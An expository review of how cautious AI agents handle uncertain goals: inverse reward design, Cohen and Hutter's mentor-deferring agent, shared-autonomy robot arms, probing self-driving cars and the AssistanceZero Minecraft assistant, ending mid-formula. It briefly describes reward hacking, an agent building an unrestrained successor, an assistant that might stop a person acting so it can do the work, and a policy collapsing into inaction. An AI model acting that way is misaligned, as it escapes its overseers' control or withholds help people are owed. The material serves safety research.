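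Suppose a new map has a 10-step detour on dirt and a 6-step shortcut that crosses two lava cells. For each lava cell, the robot assigns equal probability to values of −10, 0 and +10.

| Value of a lava cell | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that follows the average takes the shortcut, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. The number of samples affects how cautious the robot is, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme reward. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) connects the worst-case rule to value-at-risk, a financial measure of risk based on a lower percentile of a gamble's outcomes.

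A stricter version picks the worst weights separately for each step. Suppose one sample values lava at −10 and swamp at +10, while another reverses them. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both samples, ignoring step penalties, but −20 when the worst sample is chosen for each cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stricter version much more robust. They suspect this is because no single sample then has to contain the worst value for every terrain.

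Hadfield-Menell told Filan that planning for the worst case "totally failed" at first. It failed because adding a constant to every route's reward does not change which behavior is best, so the inference can't determine the constant. Suppose two routes are worth 5 and 3 under one sampled reward, and 1 and 4 under another. The second route has the better worst case, 3 against 1. If the sampling adds 100 to both values under the second reward, both routes have their worst case under the first reward, and the first route wins, 5 against 3.

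To remove the arbitrary constants, the designer has to choose a reference option and set its value to 0 under every sampled reward. The robot then takes that option unless another one beats it under all of them, so the reference determines what the robot does when it is too unsure to do anything else. If the reference is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is, and if it is the robot's average behavior in training, the robot tries to repeat that behavior. Using average behavior worked best in preliminary tests, probably because the new maps usually had a route much like the ones in training.

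The main experiment used small grid maps, with 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass in training and 5 percent lava in testing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task. The first left lava out of training. In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor gave lava the same reading as the target and the other gave it the same reading as grass. The proxy reward used only one sensor. The robot inferred that a reward based on the other sensor was just as likely, so it headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

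The other two versions had no feature for lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy gave the target a value of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. One version fitted a reward to the raw numbers, and the other first classified each cell as one of the three known terrains. With the raw numbers, the robot avoided lava about as well as in the simpler versions, and much better than a robot that took the proxy literally. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. These results are encouraging, but the test was narrow. The test maps had only one new kind of terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also drew the proxies at random in the first two versions and chose the values themselves in the other two, so they did not test rewards written by other designers.

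### What avoidance gives up

A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid terrain that would have helped. If lava in the example is worth +10 a cell, the robot gives up 24 in reward by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving it.

If Alice told the robot the value of lava before it set off, the robot would get −10, −6 or 14, an average of about −0.7. Her answer is worth 5.3 to a robot that maximizes expected reward and would otherwise take the shortcut. But it is worth nothing to a robot that judges asking by its worst outcome, because that outcome is still −10, when lava is harmful and the robot takes the detour. So if asking reduces the payoff at all, the cautious robot takes the detour without asking.

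Later work gave the robot more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each training environment and treats them all as evidence about one true reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with active learning about the true reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning updates where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Both methods are cautious and could prevent an agent from exploiting a faulty reward, but neither gives a person a say in what the agent does instead.

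### Handing control to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes a cautious agent that can ask a mentor to choose its action at any step. The mentor may be a person or a program already known to be safe. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a plan's value is a discounted average of its future rewards. At each step, the agent does the following.

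1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they cover more than a fixed share of its belief, such as 95 percent.
2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected value under any of these models is highest. Call that value *Y*.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value *X* of letting that mentor act in that world.
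4. It defers if *X* is greater than *Y* plus a random positive amount, or if *Y* is 0. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Suppose a familiar method earns 0.6 at every step. An agent assigns 90 percent probability to a model in which a new method earns 0.9, and 8 percent to a model in which it earns 0. If the agent has to consider enough models to cover 95 percent of its belief, it must include both, so it keeps to the familiar method and *Y* is 0.6. If it has to cover only 85 percent, it ignores the second model and switches at once.

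The more cautious agent never uses the new method, so it will never learn about it by itself. But suppose it expects the mentor to use the new method and draws the first model, so that *X* is 0.9. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15 percent of the time. Once the mentor has used the new method and earned 0.9, the agent can rule out the second model. The first model's probability rises to about 98 percent, which is enough to cover the required share, so the agent adopts the new method.

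Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

A third theorem shows that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody has told the agent what to avoid. The proof considers a world-model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can favor the true one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the false model among those it considers, any plan that causes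 the event looks worthless. The agent then chooses another plan, or defers if all its plans look worthless.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If it covers a share *s* of its belief, and the model in the proof has prior probability *q*, the probability of avoiding the event is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)/*q*. If *q* is 0.1 percent, an agent that covers 99.9 percent of its belief has no guarantee, and it would have to cover 99.99 percent for a guarantee of 90 percent. In a blog post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting. It is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

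The performance results assume only that the mentor's policy is one of those the agent considers possible. To conclude that the agent will avoid a disaster, we must also trust the mentor not to cause it. The mentor doesn't need to recognize the danger, because a person who fails to see that a strange sequence of actions leads to disaster may still be very unlikely to carry it out. The mentor's job is therefore easier than that of an overseer who must spot and veto every dangerous action.

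### How long the deferring lasts

Cohen and Hutter's results describe what happens eventually, but don't limit how long it takes. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives finite limits for a simpler agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It maximizes expected value, so its caution comes from its beliefs rather than a worst-case rule.

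Suppose *L* is 100, and the agent thinks that a new action has a 2 percent chance of leading to −100 forever and will otherwise earn 1. The new action is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02. If the agent also has a familiar action worth about 0.9, it takes that one without consulting anyone. It defers for safety only when its best plan is worth −1 or less, for example when every available action is unfamiliar. With this rule alone, the agent could ignore a useful new action forever, so it also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time.

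Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps on which it defers for safety is at most

*L*/(1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*)

where γ is the discount factor and *w* is the prior probability of the true environment. With *L* = 100, γ = 0.99 and *w* = 1/1000, the limit is about 69,000 steps. Protection against more complicated events raises it. The value of *L* needed to guarantee that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does doubles with each extra bit in the event's shortest description. Ten extra bits therefore raise the limit about a thousandfold.

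The random handovers also become rarer, but slowly. In the schedule Ebtekar and Cohen use for their proof, the chance of starting one at step *t* is *t* to the power −1/3, and each lasts ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the agent would still spend about 70 percent of its time following mentors around the millionth step, and about 26 percent around the billionth. So even if deferring is mathematically guaranteed to fade, an agent could still defer a great deal for as long as anyone uses it.

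Neither agent is ready to build. Cohen and Hutter's is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and Ebtekar and Cohen's cannot be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never perform better than its mentors can. It might also create a successor without the same restraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) tests familiarity more directly. The agent acts when its situation is close to relevant ones it has already asked about. Otherwise it asks the mentor, whose answers are its only feedback. The goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over the agent's whole life. This is demanding because small risks accumulate. An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe at each step has a 37 percent chance of getting through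 1,000 steps.

### What a cautious agent does instead of acting

The effect of the fallback is easiest to see in an agent that makes the same decision repeatedly. Suppose the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for an action, and acts only if its mean estimate minus one standard deviation is above 0.6. At the start, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so this lower bound is 0.21 and the agent does not act.

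If the agent does nothing, it sees no outcomes and the bound stays at 0.21 forever. This is turn-off, which also happens in a controller whose inputs are too small for it to learn anything. If the agent instead asks for help and watches a mentor take the action, each success raises the bound. After *n* successes and no failures, the mean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the bound passes 0.6 at the third success.

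| Fallback | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Asks, sees successes | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.64, acts | | |
| Asks, hears of successes from a source that is right 75% of the time | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.604, acts |
| Asks, hears of successes from a source that is right 50% of the time | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

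The agent that does nothing when unsure and the agent that asks have the same beliefs, threshold and degree of caution. The first never defers, so the claim that a cautious agent defers too much is wrong about it. The claim is partly right about the agent that asks, which may well ask more than it needs to, but only temporarily. If the true success rate is 90 percent, this agent has a 73 percent chance of acting after three answers and a 91 percent chance of acting within six, so a few unnecessary questions hardly matter over a thousand decisions.

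Some of the extra questions are also useful. A certainty-equivalent agent that acts as soon as its mean estimate is above 0.6 would start after one success, when the mean is 0.67. If the true rate is 30 percent, the first answer has a 30 percent chance of misleading it, while the chance of three successes in a row is 2.7 percent. The difference matters most if the agent gets feedback only when it asks, because an agent that stops asking too early will never discover its mistake.

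*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) shows this with language models that can pass questions to human experts. One rule for deciding when to defer uses its average estimate of the model's accuracy, and another uses a lower bound. Both rules get feedback only from questions passed to the experts. When the first rule overestimated the model's accuracy on some group of questions early on, it stopped deferring on that group and never corrected the estimate. In one setting, its total loss relative to the best policy varied from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs of 100,000 steps, and the runs that deferred less generally lost more. The more cautious rule, which used the lower bound, kept deferring for longer, and the extra deference was worthwhile because it avoided these failures.

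The agent with the lower bound still doesn't fully probe, because it asks whenever the bound is too low, no matter how few decisions remain. If the true success rate is 0.5, it will probably keep asking indefinitely, because more answers move the bound toward 0.5 and the bound won't stay above 0.6. That may be acceptable when the mentor does the job each time, but it is wasteful when the mentor only answers questions.

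Answers also have to be informative and stay relevant. As the table shows, the agent learns nothing from a source that is right half the time, however often it asks. If the situation changes after every second answer, so that earlier answers no longer apply, the bound rises to 0.56, falls back to 0.21 and never reaches the threshold. Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn to handle changes that follow a pattern, because its world-models can depend on the whole history. If a person's wishes change without a pattern, the agent has to keep asking, though some of its questions are then no longer excessive.

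## Robot arms and cars that must guess a person's goal

Cohen and Hutter's agent could hand control to a mentor whenever it was unsure. A robot arm that helps someone eat, or a car merging into traffic, usually has no mentor, but it can infer people's goals from their actions. Exact planning with a hidden goal takes too long, so several groups have built machines that use approximations. Depending on the approximation, the machines wait for people, push against them, or provoke them into showing their intentions.

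### Help that a person can ignore

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a person who picks a goal at the start of a task and an assistant that can see everything except that goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. Finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

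Fern and colleagues therefore study an easier case. For each action the person might take, the assistant has a matching "helper action", such as opening the door she is about to use. She always accepts a helper action that suits her goal, which earns the assistant a point, and she ignores any other without losing anything. The assistant can then act myopically, considering only the current step. It rules out the goals that her actions have contradicted, then offers the help that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their prior probabilities.

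Each rejected offer at least halves the total prior probability of the goals still in play. If the offer suited half of that total or more, her refusal eliminates that part. If it suited less than half, so did whatever she did instead, because the assistant had chosen the most widely suitable action. A goal with prior probability *p* can therefore survive at most log₂(1/*p*) rejections. Averaged over goals, the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the goal distribution:

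H = Σ *p*(*g*) log₂(1/*p*(*g*))

With eight equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most three bad offers, however long the task lasts. If one goal has probability 1/2 and the other seven share the rest equally, the limit on the average number of bad offers falls to 2.4. The assistant learns without planning to, because the person keeps acting and a wrong offer serves as a question without making her worse off.

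Twelve graduate students tested two myopic rules for an assistant in a grid game where they had to open a door to enter each cell. The better rule reduced their actions by 55 percent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent. In simulations of the same game, searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 percent but took about 80 times as long per action.

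In a second game, the students cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. The students could not simply ignore its mistakes. Under one rule, the assistant chose its actions as if it would know the recipe from the next step onwards and help perfectly. Under the other, it acted as if the student would do all the remaining work alone. With the first rule, the assistant often did nothing until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, and it saved 54 percent of the students' actions. With the second, it helped earlier and saved 64 percent. The difference is probably because an assistant that expects to know the goal soon has a reason to wait.

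### Averaging over goals

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied the more optimistic assumption to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. The arm infers a belief *b*(*g*) about her goal from her joystick movements. For each goal it calculates *Q*_*g*(*x*, *a*, *u*), the expected total cost if the arm is in state *x*, she gives input *u*, the arm takes action *a*, and it then does whatever is best for that goal. It looks for the action with the lowest average:

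*Q*(*b*, *a*, *u*) = Σ *b*(*g*) *Q*_*g*(*x*, *a*, *u*)

Each term assumes that the arm will know the goal after the current step. The exact problem requires a single policy that serves every goal until the evidence distinguishes them. This approximation, called hindsight optimization, instead finds the best policy for each goal and averages their costs, so it never overestimates the true cost.

The rule weights every goal by its probability, so it is not certainty-equivalent. If three objects lie ahead, the arm moves forward before it knows which one the person wants. If the arm is midway between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, so it leaves the choice to the person. The rule accounts for current uncertainty about the goal but assumes there will be none later.

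Javdani and colleagues compared this with "blending", in which the arm predicts a single goal and helps more as its confidence grows. While its confidence is low, it mostly passes on the joystick commands. Blending is cautious, and here caution amounts to deferring because a person is steering.

Ten people with experience in robotics each used both systems to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Averaging was faster (*p* = 0.006) and required less joystick input (*p* = 0.021), but people felt more in control with blending. One user who had become faster with averaging still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". The mean preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (averaging), although with so few people this was not significantly different from neutral.

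The preference changed in a harder task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues recruited 23 people to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by a robot arm. Each person made five attempts with each of four systems: direct control, blending, averaging, and full autonomy, in which the arm chose the bite. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six degrees of freedom at a time, so turning the fork to point downwards was tedious. Blending took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence required to help, and it helped only 31 percent of the time. Averaging could turn the fork immediately, because all three bites required it.

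People succeeded more often and finished sooner with averaging than with blending or direct control, and they ranked averaging above blending. Full autonomy was fastest, but one user complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". A robot that defers leaves the person to do the work as well as choose the goal, and in this task much of the work was the same whichever goal the person chose.

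If the averaging arm had located a bite slightly wrongly, it also kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it. Its possible goals included only the positions that its camera had found, so it could not infer from her steering that she wanted a different one. Milli and colleagues' robot overrode people for a similar reason when its model lacked a feature they cared about.

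### Two cups and a silent person

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their rule never selects actions to gather information and performs poorly when such actions are needed. They still consider it suitable for shared control because a person with a joystick keeps supplying information, but that reason no longer applies if the person stops.

A robot has to hand a person one of two cups, and she is equally likely to want either. The penalty is 0 for the right cup and 10 for the wrong one, so guessing has an average penalty of 5. Asking adds a penalty of 1 and reveals which cup she wants. Waiting one step adds 0.1 and reveals nothing, because she won't say which cup she wants unless asked. Three controllers would estimate the penalties as follows.

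| Controller | Guess | Ask | Wait one step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Guesses |
| Averaging over goals | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | Waits |
| Planner that predicts its future beliefs | 5 | 1 | 1.1 | Asks |

The certainty-equivalent controller picks one cup and treats it as the right one. The averaging controller assumes that the right cup will be revealed at the next step whatever it does, so it assigns waiting a penalty of only 0.1. The true penalty is 1.1, because the robot will be just as unsure at the next step and will still have to ask. At that step, the controller calculates the same three figures and waits again. After ten steps, it has accumulated a penalty of 1, the same as for asking, and still has not identified the cup she wants. It would hand over a cup only if the chance of error fell below 1 percent, where the expected penalty for guessing is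 less than 0.1.

The averaging controller stalls because it plans as if its uncertainty will disappear by itself. The stall looks like turn-off, but caution doesn't cause it. The controller therefore needs a realistic estimate of how soon information will arrive, and making it bolder would be the wrong repair.

If the person reveals her choice with probability *q* at each step, the average penalty for waiting is 0.1/*q*, which is less than the penalty for asking when *q* is above 10 percent. Someone steering a robot arm easily meets that condition. The same rule could therefore work well while the user is steering with a joystick but fail completely once she has left the room.

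The robot may also not know how reliable an answer is. Suppose it can ask another member of the household, who is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing. The answer is then wrong a quarter of the time, so the average loss from asking is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. A robot that knew which kind of adviser it had would ask a reliable one, for a loss of 1, and make its own guess if the adviser was unreliable, for an average loss of 5. Its overall average would be 3. Learning which kind of adviser it has therefore reduces the average loss by 0.5 for every later cup, and a planner should count this when it decides whether to ask the first time.

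De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built a planner that makes a similar calculation about the person it advises. The planner suggests actions, and she decides what to do. It isn't told what she wants or which biases might lead her to reject good advice. It simulates many possible people and computes how each response would change its estimates, so a suggestion can be valuable partly for what the response reveals. For a day trip, suggesting a museum would reveal more about her tastes than suggesting lunch, which nearly everyone would accept.

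In simulations, this assistant did better than assistants that first learned a person's preferences and then took over her decisions. A hybrid that could also act on its own did even better, but the person could no longer reject every bad action before it was taken.

### Cars that provoke an answer

A car can edge towards a gap to see whether the driver in the next lane will make room, since it cannot easily ask her. Hu and Fisac's *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* describes a planner for such situations. In their highway example, the car does not know which lane the other driver prefers or how attentive she is. She makes room if she is attentive but not if she is distracted.

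The planner builds a tree of scenarios, each with a sampled lane preference, level of attention and disturbance. For the first few steps, it works out what the car would observe in each scenario and updates its belief. It can therefore identify which maneuvers would distinguish an attentive driver from a distracted one. To save computation, it then stops branching and assumes no further belief updates. The car carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Javdani and colleagues' rule assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step, whereas this planner estimates how much will remain and how that depends on the car's movements.

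Control engineers call this implicit dual control. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts it with explicit dual control, which adds a bonus for information to the objective. In the version that Hu and Fisac tested, the bonus is a constant λ times the reduction in entropy. Resolving a 50-50 uncertainty between two possibilities therefore adds 0.69λ (with natural logarithms), whether or not the answer could change the car's route. The bonus also does not increase when the answer would inform more decisions.

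Hu and Fisac compared both kinds with planners that did not probe, and simulated each planner setting 100 times. The table gives the average time to plan one action.

| Planner | Plans to learn | One other person | Three other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | No | 0.33 s | 0.78 s |
| Scenario tree without learning | No | 0.18 s | 1.37 s |
| Scenario tree with an information bonus | Yes | 0.48 s | 4.17 s |
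| Scenario tree with predicted learning | Yes | 0.48 s | 4.03 s |

The probing planners achieved a better trade-off between collisions and driving performance, and the implicit one consistently drove better than the one with a bonus. In one run, the implicit planner drove up the middle of the road behind another driver, which helped it identify her lane preference. When that preference changed, the car turned sharply and avoided her, while all the planners that did not probe collided. In another run, the implicit planner overtook in 6 seconds. A planner that adapted to the driver without probing was still behind her after 10 seconds, because it had not learned that she would make room.

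These results support probing, but the tests were far from road conditions. The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15 percent even at its least cautious setting, but a rate anywhere near that would be disastrous in traffic. The simulation penalized collisions but did not rule them out. The car also needed a new action every 0.2 seconds, and both probing planners took longer than that to compute one. The simulated drivers followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planners used to predict them, so the planners were never tested on drivers who behaved in ways their model did not allow for.

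Later planners probe similarly. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) also applies dual control to joining a highway. In an example from *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car on a ramp speeds up after 0.8 seconds to see how the driver on the main road responds. She yields, and at 5.2 seconds the car merges ahead of her without braking. Most of the benefit came after the 1.5 seconds that the planner looks ahead. Such a planner may not probe if the benefit would come only much later.

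### Keeping a probe from becoming a collision

Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, add a safety filter, or "shield", to the probing planner. The shield overrides the planner with a fallback maneuver when a collision is imminent. They add it because a planner that only keeps the probability of a collision low can still crash if the other driver does something unlikely.

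The shield conflicts with probing. A car that edges towards another to see how its driver reacts will often come close to triggering the shield, and emergency maneuvers are slow and uncomfortable. The planner therefore includes the shield in its predictions and weighs what a probe might reveal against the disadvantages of an emergency maneuver. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) had already introduced this kind of planning, without probing. In driving simulations that used human trajectories recorded by Waymo, it outperformed a planner that did not anticipate the shield. The later version also accounts for other drivers' responses to the car.

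In a demonstration with one-tenth-scale cars, a car that anticipated the shield but did not probe was too conservative and failed to overtake. One that probed without anticipating the shield overtook aggressively and set off emergency overrides. A car that did both overtook efficiently and safely. The test favored probing, because the other car was programmed to make way whenever the overtaking car came close enough.

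The planner in *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) varies the safety limits instead. It tightens them while the other driver's intentions are ambiguous and relaxes them as its confidence grows. The aim is to avoid both unsafe maneuvers and the "Frozen Robot Problem", in which a robot is too unsure of the people around it to move. A frozen robot resembles a controller in turn-off, although it may still learn something if the people keep moving. One drawback is that tight limits at the start probably allow only gentle probes when the car has the least information about the other driver.

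Safety can also be a reason to probe. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* points out that a robot can stay safe only with respect to its own model of a person. The paper therefore studies robots that explore within safety limits to improve that model, which lets them move through more of the space they share with people.

### When a person would rather not be probed

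A probing arm that didn't know which of two cups a joystick user wanted would move to where her next input would differ most depending on her choice, which might mean moving against her. Javdani and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as an oracle to be queried, and they see it as an advantage that their rule never opposes the user to gather information. Neither their grasping study nor their feeding study included a probing arm, so the studies don't show how much people would mind one. But some users disliked an arm that moved on its own to help them, and they would probably dislike an arm even more if it moved to test them.

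In traffic, a probe usually burdens someone other than the person the car serves. Suppose a car estimates a 50 percent chance that another driver will yield. Dropping in behind her has a cost of 3 for the car. Cutting in ahead has a cost of 0 if she yields and 10 if she does not, or 5 on average. A nudge has a cost of 0.5 and reveals what she will do. The car can then cut in only if she will yield, so its expected cost falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is 1 less than dropping in behind without a nudge. If the nudge's cost to her in braking and alarm is more than 1, the two of them together are worse off, even before counting the time she loses by yielding. Hu and Fisac's planner minimizes only the car's own cost, though they suggest that later versions could include other people's.

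A physical probe can also change what it is meant to measure. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a car that reduces its uncertainty by influencing the human driver's behavior. A driver who brakes when a car moves towards her may be cooperative or startled, and a planner that does not distinguish the two will overestimate how willing she is to yield. Hu and Fisac leave to future work how the car's decisions affect a driver's hidden state, so their planner would not account for the possibility that repeated nudges might make her less cooperative.

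A car that nudges toward another driver and drops back if she holds her position has, in a sense, deferred to her, because her response decided who went first. But the nudge also made it more dangerous for her to refuse, which a spoken question would not do. A probing controller can therefore be pushier than one that never tries to learn, such as a cautious car that stays behind.

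## A Minecraft assistant that does not know what to build

The arms and cars discussed so far had only a few goals to choose among, such as three bites of food or a driver's preferred lane. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues took on a far larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. They trained two assistants, each with a different algorithm. One did almost nothing, and the other built about a quarter of the house.

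### The game

The two players share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. At each step, a player can place a block, break one, move or do nothing. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps. Only the person can see the goal, a house from a collection that volunteers built for an earlier study. More than 10^400 goals are possible, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20.

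Both players receive +1 whenever either of them places or breaks a block correctly and −1 for a mistake. Moving or doing nothing earns 0. If the assistant has a probability *p* of placing a block correctly and otherwise makes a mistake, placing it earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 50 percent. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, while the final decorations require a lot.

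### Training that ended in inaction

The first algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which tries actions and makes the ones that lead to higher rewards more likely. The assistant trained with a simulated person, a neural network that imitated recordings of five people. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested each assistant with the same simulated person in 1,000 games with new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
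|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The person's actions are the blocks she placed or broke. The standard PPO assistant, which had a memory of the game so far, contributed nothing. Rewarding an assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. Of the 21 PPO variants in their appendix, the best built 7.2 percent of the house and the worst built −14.4 percent, which means it did more harm than good.

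They attribute the failure to noise. The reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so PPO makes both actions less frequent until the assistant builds little or nothing.

Suppose an untrained assistant places the right block 10 percent of the time. It loses 0.8 points per block on average, so doing nothing is better. It could gain 0.6 points per block by placing only blocks it was 80 percent sure of, but it has to learn this from scores that also include the person's results. If those results have a standard deviation of 3 points, the assistant needs about 100 such blocks before the gain exceeds two standard errors. An assistant that has already learned to avoid placing blocks will take a long time to place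 that many.

This resembles a cautious controller's turn-off but has a different cause. PPO has no variance term that shrinks its actions, and its assistant became inactive because doing nothing had scored better than guessing. The assistant still gets information about the house by watching the person build, but it no longer gets evidence about how well its own blocks would score.

A smaller experiment produced such a collapse with only a slight penalty. In *MysteryPath*, a game in which an agent must keep to a path, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The penalty does not change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never leaves it. But success fell to zero for every type of network tested, and the agents stayed where they could avoid the penalty until time ran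 out. They still acted very randomly, but only within the safe area. Bonuses for exploring restored two of the networks to a success rate of 55 to 60 percent. The same penalty caused no collapse in a second game, which had no comparable safe place. Like the agents in *MysteryPath*, the Minecraft assistant always has a safe option, because it can stand still.

The collapse may also depend on using one network for every situation. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) studies policies that can decline to answer and lose points for wrong answers. Such policies can end up declining everything. The paper proves that a policy with a separate adjustable number for each prompt avoids this, provided the prompts are not too close to the borderline. In a numerical check, such a policy answered 25.9 percent of prompts, the same share as a perfectly rational one. When prompts share a network, learning to decline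 the hard ones can probably make the policy decline easy ones too, so an assistant that has learned not to guess at decorations might also stop digging foundations.

### Planning with a prediction of the house

Laidlaw and colleagues' second algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network takes the history of the game as input and estimates how promising each action is, how much future reward to expect, which block belongs in each cell, and what the person will do next. During training, the algorithm compares the last two estimates with the true house and the person's actual moves. These predictions can therefore improve even in games where the assistant places no blocks, so early mistakes do not stop the assistant from learning the way they did with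 PPO.

The assistant uses the predictions in a tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game. Each simulation works as follows.

1. It picks an assistant action that has a high estimated value, or that the network considers promising and the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a reply at random from the network's prediction of what the person will do.
3. It adds both moves to the history and estimates their reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
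4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not visited before. There it runs the network to get new predictions, and uses the estimated future reward to update the values of the earlier moves.

The assistant trained with 100 simulations per move built 27 percent of the house and saved the simulated person 42 actions. The search was useful mainly during training, which pushes the network to choose the actions that the search favors. In the test, the network did equally well without the search.

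The comparison with PPO was not perfectly even, because AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million game steps and PPO on about 4.9 million, according to the settings in the appendix. More steps probably would not have helped PPO, since its policy had already settled into inaction. Predicting the house did not help either, because PPO had no search that could use the prediction. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a goal-prediction task to the best PPO variant, the share of the house it built fell from 7.2 to 2.8 percent.

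They also removed parts of AssistanceZero in a separate set of tests. The full version built 25.2 percent of the house in these tests. Without memory, the assistant built −0.6 percent, and the person needed 192 actions instead of 154. The assistant built 18.1 percent without the term in the algorithm that stops its predictions from drifting towards the houses it has seen most recently.

### Beliefs that change inside the search

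Whether this assistant can plan to learn depends on what happens to its belief about the house during a simulation. If the belief stayed fixed, the assistant could react to evidence but could not foresee it. The appendix gives the estimated reward of a simulated step as

Σ *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ) *p*(θ | *h*′)

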